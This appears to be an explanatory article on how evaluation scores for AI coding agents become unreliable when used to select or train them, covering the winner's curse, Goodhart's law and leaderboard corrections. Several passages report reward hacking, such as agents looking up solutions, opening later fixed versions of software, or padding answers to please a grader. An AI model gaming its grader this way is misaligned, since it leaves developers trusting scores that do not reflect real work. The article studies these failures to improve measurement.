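# Why evaluation metrics fail when reused as optimisation targets for agents

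## What changes when a score becomes a target

An evaluation metric is a rule that gives an agent's output or behaviour a score. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, such as reading files, editing code and running programs. The metric only estimates the output's true value, which is how well it does what the agent's designers wanted. Developers use scores to compare finished agents, to choose which agent to keep and to train the next one. A metric that is good enough for comparing agents can mislead developers badly when they use it to select or train them.

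Suppose a company tests 16 candidate agents on 500 coding tasks. Each task describes a fault in real software, and the agent has to write a patch, a change to the code that repairs it. A grader, the program that computes the score, then runs a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of the code. The agent passes the task only if every test passes. The agents' true pass rates, meaning the share of all tasks of this kind that each would solve correctly, average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so most lie between 58% and 62%. The company does not know these rates and sees only the agents' scores on the 500 tasks.

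### Three uses of one score

If a company tests one agent and only reports its score, say 61%, an error in that score doesn't change the agent. If the score is 2 points too high, readers overestimate the agent by 2 points.

It can also use the scores to select, either by running all 16 agents and keeping the one with the highest score, or by having a single agent write 16 patches for the same fault and keeping the highest-scoring patch. A candidate whose score errs in its favour is more likely to win, so the winning score tends to overstate the candidate's true value (statisticians call this the winner's curse).

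Or it can train, using the score as a reward that updates the agent. One round of reinforcement learning, the usual method, goes roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, say eight. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The grader runs the tests on all eight. Suppose three attempts pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0.
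3. The training program compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.375. The passing attempts come out at +0.625 and the failing ones at −0.375.
4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the three become more likely and attempts like the five less likely.

The next round starts from the changed policy (the agent's current tendency to produce each possible output). The calculation uses only the verdicts, so an attempt that passed because the tests missed a fault receives the same +0.625 as one that repaired the software.

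If an agent's eight attempts at a task all pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the agent learns nothing from the task. In interviews for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain spoke to 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted the agent to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Those figures also give a rough idea of how many outputs a grader has to judge.

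Reporting, selection and training differ in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly each process favours high scores. Reporting exerts none. Selection exerts some, but the number of candidates limits it. Suppose that one output in 10,000 contains a trick that always passes the tests. Drawing 16 outputs and keeping the best gives at most a 16 in 10,000 chance of selecting the trick. Training has no such limit. At 64 attempts per task, the trick turns up about once in every 156 tasks, and if each round of updates then raised its odds by half, it would make up more than half of all outputs after 23 rounds. Real updates are less regular, but they still compound, unlike selection from a fixed list of candidates.

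### Sampling error and grader error

Measurement error is the score minus the true value, whatever the cause. Some of it is sampling error: 500 tasks are a small sample of all the tasks the company cares about. For an agent with a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error, which is the typical size of this error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The 16 agents truly differ by about 2 points, so a ranking of their scores reflects luck about as much as merit. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error into a part that comes from which questions happen to be in the set and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging over repeated runs removes only the second part. More tasks reduce both, though slowly, and the company would need 2,000 of them to halve its 2.2 points.

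Grader error is a wrong verdict on an individual output, and adding more tasks of the same quality does not reduce it. The tests may reject a correct patch (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and both errors are common. The company's 500 tasks follow the pattern of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024 and that much of the industry used to track progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers re-examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that fixes the fault under any other name fails. The 138 were tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, so the percentage does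 not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would be flawed. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

False positives take more work to find, because someone has to write better tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes generating tests for code that the existing ones never exercise, then writing plausible but wrong patches that pass the old tests and adding tests that catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about one in five, according to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of those patches may have been correct. The review notes that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required behaviour specific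 to the reference solution, and the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove those tests before counting.

Datacurve measured both error rates in an audit that VentureBeat reported in May 2026. The company had a language model re-judge the patches of ten agent configurations on 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Compared with the model's judgements, which can also be wrong, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. With such a grader, an agent that truly solves 60% of tasks would score about 49% (0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085), whether it was tested on 500 tasks or five million. Whether this matters depends on how the score is used. If the grader errs at the same rates for all 16 agents, every score comes out too low, but a better agent still scores higher on average.

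When the grader is a language model, its verdicts vary from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average when the judge saw the same question again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the usual error bars leave out disagreement between judges and the effect of the wording of the judge's instructions, so they understate the total uncertainty.

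### Goodhart's law

The idea that a measure can become unreliable once it is put to use is older than machine learning. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should be enough to control the amount of money. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high interest on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which inflated the money figures. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not made its main indicator, continued to behave as before. Goodhart noticed that in other countries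 too, the measure that broke down most was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to watch.

In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government tries to rely on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. The better-known wording of his claim, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

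*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a score stops tracking value once it becomes a target, and two of them require only selection. In the regressional case, selecting a high score also selects a favourable error, so the true value falls short of the score. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with basketball, where height helps but a random seven-foot person would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3". In the extremal case, very high scores occur only in conditions where the old link between score and value no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.

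The other two mechanisms require somebody to act. In the causal case, the score and the value are linked only indirectly, so raising the score does not raise the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but a model that learns to please a grader by writing at length produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial case, somebody with other aims uses their knowledge of the metric to score well on it, as when an aspiring basketball player lies about their height.

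The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the purely statistical one. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is also the mildest form. In their simple model, where the error is normally distributed, a higher score still means a higher expected true value, though the result tends to be worse than the score suggests. The other three forms can make the true value fall while the score rises. Training can produce them because it changes the agent in response to the metric. The closest match to this in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is the cobra effect, named after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their graders, and warned that its results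 might stop holding once models could.

### Why metrics end up as rewards

Developers keep turning metrics into rewards, despite the long-known risk, largely for practical reasons. An evaluation and a training environment consist of the same parts: a task, a setting in which the agent can act, and a grader. Barber and Denain's first example of a training environment is a software repository with failing tests, much like a SWE-bench Verified task, and they list benchmarking and training as two uses of the same product. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) presents this reuse as an advantage. Reuse also saves money, since a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to make. The company with the 500 tasks could start training on them without any new components, by using the scores as rewards.

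*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how, a decade ago, language researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on the same metrics they used to evaluate them. These metrics counted the words an output shared with a reference text, and the systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored highly. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem, and for a while researchers could validate a new metric in evaluation and then use it as a reward.

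Gehrmann complains that this route has since fallen into disuse. One research community now builds evaluation metrics and another builds reward models, which are trained to score outputs during reinforcement learning. Both are making the same kind of object, but they seldom read each other's work. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Gehrmann also ran two small tests to see whether the separation does any harm. On a reward-model benchmark for translation, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, though the metric did clearly worse on translations into English. On judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, general language models matched human ratings less closely than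 an older model built for that purpose. Two tests are too few to establish that reward models are worse in general, but they do show that published comparisons had left out an obvious competitor.

According to the paper, a metric can rank whole systems correctly and still rank individual outputs poorly. A leaderboard only requires ranking systems, but the training loop compares eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks, so it needs a metric that ranks individual outputs well. A metric's good record on leaderboards is therefore weak evidence that it will make a good reward. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but advises against merging them, partly because of Goodhart's law. If everyone trains on the same few measures, nobody has an independent one left.

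People who build training tasks worry most about the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high score without doing the task, as the most important mark of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved." Another described models that look up the solution or open later versions of the software in which the bug is already fixed. The 2022 paper judged its models incapable of this kind of behaviour. Making a grader resistant to hacking takes many rounds of repair, and hacking remained a top concern even though models' behaviour had improved over the previous year. The interviews show what practitioners worry about but not how often hacking happens, and some of the interviewees sell training environments.

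The environment builders worry about tests that accept wrong patches. OpenAI's engineers, who looked at tasks a model kept failing, mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct patches. On a leaderboard the two errors have similar effects, since one adds a point and the other removes one. In training, accepting a wrong patch also makes similar patches more likely. How much harm this does depends on whether the patch passed by chance or because of something the agent can learn to repeat.

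## Calculating how much the highest score overstates

If measurement errors are purely random, the company can calculate how far the winning agent's score is likely to exceed its true pass rate. The calculation uses the number of agents, the spread of their scores, and how much of that spread reflects real differences between them. For 16 agents and 500 tasks, the likely excess is about 2.9 percentage points.

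### From the winning score to the true value

Each agent's score is its true pass rate plus an error. We assume that the errors average zero, that each agent's error is unrelated to its true pass rate and to the other agents' errors, and that true pass rates and errors both follow normal distributions. The true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, so their variance is 4 squared points. Sampling error on 500 tasks has a variance of 4.8 squared points. Variances of unrelated quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 8.8 squared points and a standard deviation, *s*, of about 2.97 points.

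Reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation in true value:

$$r = \frac{4}{4 + 4.8} \approx 0.45$$

The ratio *r* is also the fraction of a high score's lead over the average that is real, on average. A straight line that predicts true value from score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. Because the error is unrelated to the true value, the covariance equals the variance of the true values, so the slope is 4/8.8, which is *r*. An agent that scores 1 point above average can therefore be expected to have a true value about 0.45 points above average. If the distributions are normal, this holds at every score, including the highest.

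The height of the top score depends on *m*(*N*), the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one draw to be the largest, it has to land at some value *z* while the other *N* − 1 fall below *z*, and any of the *N* draws can be the one. This gives an integral that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, evaluates numerically:

$$m(N) = N\int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

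Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw falls below *z*. The result grows slowly: *m*(2) is 0.56, *m*(10) is 1.54, *m*(16) is about 1.77 and *m*(50) is 2.25.

On average, then:

- the winner's score exceeds the average by *s*·*m*(*N*), which is about 5.2 points;
- the winner's true value exceeds the average by *r*·*s*·*m*(*N*), about 2.4 points;
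- the score overstates the true value by (1 − *r*)·*s*·*m*(*N*), about 2.9 points.

The company sees a winner at about 65.2% and gets an agent that truly solves about 62.4%. (Breeders use the same rule to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will keep, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out.) Changing the number of agents or tasks gives the following averages, in percentage points:

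| Agents | Tasks | Winner's score above average | Winner's true value above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 500 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 125 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Testing 100 agents instead of 16 finds an agent that is about 1 point better, but the winning score is less reliable. With 125 tasks, the winner has the highest score in the table but nearly the lowest true ability.

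The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful here, because all 16 agents attempt the same 500 tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score rises, which doesn't help any one agent win. If half of the error variance of 4.8 squared points is shared in this way, only 2.4 comes from luck that differs between agents, and the expected overstatement falls from 2.9 points to about 1.7. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors, and it fails for errors with heavy tails, where very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

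### The optimizer's curse

Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if no single estimate is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this general result in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. Arbuzov cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

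Smith and Winkler's first example has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 85% of a standard deviation. It rises to 103% with four options and 154% with ten. These figures are *m*(3), *m*(4) and *m*(10). When the options are equally good, reliability is zero and the winner's entire lead is error.

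The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on normal distributions or on independence. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is at most as high as the best option's. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overstatement averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

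Real differences between the options reduce the overstatement, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* raised the figure to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. The highest estimate in that example belongs to the best option 73% of the time, so the overstatement can be considerable even when the choice is usually right.

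### Shrinking the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how true values are spread before anyone sees the scores. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularised the idea, quotes their summary of it as treating the results of the analysis "as uncertain". In the normal case the combination is a weighted average:

$$\text{shrunk score} = r \times \text{score} + (1 - r) \times \text{prior mean}$$

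Suppose the company's winner solves 326 of the 500 tasks, or 65.2%. The prior mean is 60% and *r* is 0.45, so the winner's lead of 5.2 points over the mean shrinks to about 2.4, and its estimated pass rate is 62.4%. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

The calculation doesn't use the number of agents, because the prior already accounts for how rare good agents are. An agent that scores 65.2% has the same expected pass rate whether it beat 15 others or 99. Only about one agent in 160 has a true pass rate of 65% or more on such tasks. Agents with a true pass rate of 62% are far more common, and a few of them score higher by chance.

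### Picking the wrong agent

An inflated score may lead the company to plan around an agent that solves 65% of its tasks when the true rate is lower, or to choose the wrong agent. Shrinkage corrects the overestimate, but it doesn't change the choice when all the scores are equally noisy. Every score then moves toward 60% by the same proportion, so the order stays the same and the top scorer is still the best choice given the scores.

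Because the scores are noisy, the company still won't always pick the best agent. If it could see the true pass rates, its pick would average 63.5% instead of 62.4%. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) treats this loss, which decision theorists call regret, separately from the overstatement. No adjustment can recover it when the scores are equally noisy. But testing each agent on 2,000 tasks would raise the winner's expected pass rate to 63.1%.

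When some scores are noisier than others, the top scorer may be the wrong choice. Say the company tests agent A on all 500 tasks but agent B, which is expensive to run, on only 100:

| Agent | Tasks | Score | Error variance | Reliability | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 64% | 4.8 | 0.45 | 61.8% |
| B | 100 | 66% | 24 | 0.14 | 60.9% |

B scores higher, but A is the better choice. Ranking by raw score therefore favours options that were measured badly. Arbuzov simulated ten bidders who value the same item and differ only in the size of their errors. The bidder with the largest errors won 20.5% of the contests, and the one with the smallest won 0.85%.

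A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so the box labelled 60 held fewer coins than the one labelled 50. The reader chose the numbers to produce this result. If the true contents of the nine boxes had varied widely, the box labelled 60 might have been worth choosing.

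The problem is harder when nobody knows which scores are noisy, because an extreme score is then itself a sign of noise. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu for this case. If reliability varies enough between options, always choosing the top performer can be predictably wrong.

### What more graders can fix

A common response to noisy grading is to average several graders. Suppose *k* graders each make an error with variance σ² about an agent, and any two graders' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average then has an error variance of

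$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

The part of the error that is separate for each grader shrinks as *k* grows, but the part they share does not shrink at all. Setting this variance equal to σ²/*k*<sub>eff</sub> gives the number of independent graders that would do equally well:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 12/10.9, or about 1.1, independent judges. The eleven extra judges reduce the typical error by less than 5%. However many judges the company adds, they can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation.

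Measured correlations between language-model judges are lower than 0.9 but high enough to matter. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

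More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time on the same kind of task, choosing the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right more often, 93.3% of the time against 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, so a panel with a higher number can still be less accurate if its judges are weak.

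Shared error also limits how far a panel of judges can reduce the winner's curse. Arbuzov models a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, where each judge's scores combine lasting biases for or against particular models with random variation. One judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09 on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of success). With ten judges, the overstatement falls to 0.66 if their biases are uncorrelated, but only to 1.07 if the biases have a correlation of 0.9. Adding more judges with that correlation could not reduce it below 0.89. Arbuzov's parameters are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated them from a real panel.

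An error that shifts every agent's score equally doesn't change the ranking. But if every judge scores long explanations higher, the wordiest agent gains an advantage that averaging their scores doesn't remove. Adding judges doesn't reduce sampling error either. They all judge the same 500 tasks, so if those tasks happen to suit an agent, it gets a higher score from every judge.

### When a correction helps

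The usual objection to shrinkage is that somebody has to supply the prior. Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions). One answer is to estimate the prior from the scores. If the 16 scores have a variance of 8.8 and sampling error accounts for 4.8, the remaining 4 must come from real differences. But an estimate from 16 scores is rough, with a standard error here of about 3.2. The variance of the real differences could easily be 0.8 or 7.2, which would put reliability between 0.14 and 0.6 and the winner's shrunk score between 60.7% and 63.1%. Berman and colleagues give the same warning about small numbers of candidates, and add that shrinkage understates a candidate that really is far better than the rest.

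Ben-Haim prefers a rule that needs no prior about how good agents usually are. The company sets the lowest pass rate it would accept and picks the agent whose score is the most standard errors above that minimum. However, the choice then depends on the minimum the company sets. If it requires 60%, agent A has a margin of 1.8 standard errors and agent B a margin of 1.2, so it picks A. If it requires 63%, the margins are 0.5 and 0.6, so it picks B.

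Other corrections split the data instead of using a prior. In cross-fitting, the company would pick a winner on 250 tasks, score it on the other 250, swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the selection bias because no agent is scored on the tasks used to choose it. However, the company chooses each winner from half as much data, and may choose a different agent each time. If two agents truly differ by 2 points and their errors are independent, the company picks the worse one 26% of the time with 500 tasks each and 32% of the time with 250.

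Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections in simulated experiments. When two options were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. When they differed greatly, the uncorrected score was already accurate and corrections mostly added variance. Whenever the choice between options mattered, choosing by uncorrected score worked best. The simulation most like the company's case used small differences like those found on a commercial platform for testing web pages, with 5,700 visitors split among 2 to 10 options. Choosing the top scorer lost the least there too, although cross-fitting and shrinkage gave better estimates of the winner's value. The options in each simulation had similar numbers of observations, so the result about choosing doesn't cover cases like agents A and B, where unequal noise can change the order.

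A company that only wants the best of 16 equally tested agents can therefore pick the top scorer without correcting the scores. It needs a correction when the size of the gain matters. Suppose its current agent solves 60% of tasks and a replacement is worth the cost only if it solves at least 63%. The winner's raw score of 65.2% would justify the switch, but the shrunk score of 62.4% would not.

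## Deciding how noisy a published comparison may be

Comparing finished agents puts the least optimisation pressure on a metric, because nobody has trained the agents on the scores. How much noise is acceptable in the comparison depends on the decision. A company that picks the wrong one of two nearly equal agents loses little. A company that will switch only to an agent that solves at least 63% of tasks needs to know the pass rate to within about one percentage point. A developer who announces a record needs to know that the new agent is better than the old one.

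### Correcting a published leaderboard

The company's overstatement of 2.9 points came from an assumed spread of true pass rates. On a public leaderboard nobody knows that spread, and the errors are related because every entry attempts the same tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement from the entries' task-by-task results instead. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries in February 2026, each a model together with the software that runs it as an agent. The method works like this:

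1. Put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per entry.
2. Draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, allowing repeats. Each row keeps all 173 results, so a task that was easy for everyone stays easy for everyone.
3. Rank the entries on the drawn tasks. Take the winner's score on those tasks and subtract its score on all 500. The excess is the winner's luck in this draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
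5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

Repeating the steps with the runner-up of each draw gives the correction for second place, and so on down the list.

The number 268 is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down. The standard bootstrap draws all 500 rows, which corrects too little here. The published gaps between entries are partly luck, but resampling carries them over as if they were real, so the published leader wins too many of the draws. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh those gaps. Xu and colleagues checked this in a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true pass rates. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Their correction reduced this excess to 0.21 points, the standard bootstrap reduced it to 0.46, and shrinking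 the scores toward a prior fitted to all the entries reduced it to only 1.10. Shrinking probably did worst because one smooth prior for 173 very unequal entries doesn't capture how closely the leaders are bunched.

Two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded 1 point. The table shows six of the 14, including two sets of simulated customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench and two benchmarks of questions for chat models, LiveBench and WildBench.

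| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

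The top tier contains the entries that the tasks cannot clearly separate from the leader. Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of draws for each entry, then group entries whose ranges all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. There are few telecom tasks, but one entry leads on them by a wide margin, so its score needs little correction.

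The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven records may still reflect real improvements, because the estimate applies to the leaders of February 2026 and the previous record holders' scores were inflated too. A better test of a record would compare the new and old entries task by task.

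### How far to trust the correction

Xu and colleagues also tested the correction on real results. They split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times, ranked the entries on one half and scored the winner again on the other. The gap between the winner's two scores averaged 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced it to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified the gap fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks it fell only from 7.83 to 3.22. These gaps would be smaller on a full leaderboard, because half a benchmark is noisier than the whole.

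The correction removes most of the average error but much less of the error in any single score. In the simulation, it reduced the typical error of the winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the list of entries is fixed. The proofs also assume that entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them, which Xu and colleagues call an idealisation. When one entry is clearly ahead, the correction can subtract too much. For two simulated models with true pass rates of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points.

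SWE-bench Verified's tasks aren't fully independent, because they come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 points to 1.16. (The 0.9 points above is an average over first and second place, which the two leaders share.) But the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four, so its size is much less certain than the correction. The method also doesn't account for grader errors, differences between repeated runs, or tuning by submitters who have seen earlier scores.

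### How many tasks are enough

If the leading entries are equally good, the winner's overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the number of tasks, *n*:

$$n \gtrsim \left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here ε is the overstatement the organiser will accept, and δ is the current overstatement times the square root of the current number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25.1. The benchmark would therefore need 631 tasks to limit the overstatement to 1 point, 2,522 for half a point and 10,086 for a quarter of a point.

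The company's agents differ in quality, so extra tasks reduce the overstatement by a larger fraction than the rule predicts. If the agents were equally good, using 2,000 tasks instead of 500 would halve the overstatement, from 3.9 points to 1.9. With their real differences, it falls from about 2.9 points to about 0.9, because those differences account for 77% of the variation in scores with 2,000 tasks, up from 45% with 500.

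A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, so the 1,500 extra tasks would cost $300,000 to $3 million, and the company would get an agent that is on average 0.7 points better. The company's estimate of the winner's pass rate would still have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the average winner, with an estimated pass rate of 63.1%, would be almost as likely to miss the 63% threshold as to reach it.

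Showing that one agent beats another takes even more tasks, because both scores contain errors. Suppose the company wants a true difference of 2 points to be twice the standard error of the measured difference. It needs 4,800 tasks if the two agents' errors are unrelated, but only 2,400 if the agents share half of their error variance because they attempt the same tasks.

### When submitters see their scores and try again

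These calculations assume that nobody changed an agent in response to its score. On many leaderboards, developers submit an agent, see the result, adjust the agent and submit again. The tasks then become a selection set, because their scores decide which agent is kept. Held-out tasks must never influence that choice, so these tasks no longer qualify, even if the organiser keeps them secret.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much a submitter can learn from scores alone. In its example, participants in a competition predict hidden yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits random sets of guesses, keeps those that score at least 50% and takes a majority vote among them on each label. On average, the kept sets match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would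 score about 52.6% and the vote about 61%, but the vote would be right only half the time on new labels.

For *k* entries fixed in advance and *n* test items, the largest error grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). An attacker who uses the feedback can make it grow much faster, as √(*k*/*n*). The attack would fail on the company's coding tasks, since a random patch almost never passes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that attacks of this kind also get weaker as the number of possible answers per question grows. But a developer who tries 50 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps whatever raises the score is still using the same feedback.

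### Releasing less information

One remedy is to reveal less about the hidden tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, which compares every result on the hidden data with the result on data the developer can see. Suppose the company publishes 500 tasks, hides another 500 and sets a threshold of 3 points. If an agent scores 66% on the public tasks and 65% on the hidden ones, the company reports 66%, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the hidden score is 58%, the company reports 58% plus a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out.

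The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single hidden task. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough hidden data, every answer given before the budget runs out is probably close to the truth, no matter how the developer chose the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the amount of hidden data, provided few of them reveal a large gap between the public and hidden scores.

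However, the theorem's formula requires about 5.5 million hidden tasks to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The proof is conservative and the method may work with far fewer, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for 500 tasks.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, needs no public tasks. The organiser stores each team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. A team's published score can rise only a limited number of times, so the team learns little about the hidden tasks however often it submits.

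The Ladder guarantees that the published score matches the true value of the team's best submission to within an error of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. It doesn't give an accurate score for every submission. With *n* = 500 tasks and *k* = 100 submissions, the guarantee is very weak, because it allows an error of about 40 points.

In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt ran their voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the usual method, publishing every score, soon became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, and the ranking hardly changed.

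The version used in these tests sets its own step, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new and old submissions' scores. If two coding agents get different verdicts on 15% of 500 tasks, the step is about 1.7 points, twice the median increase in the record score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

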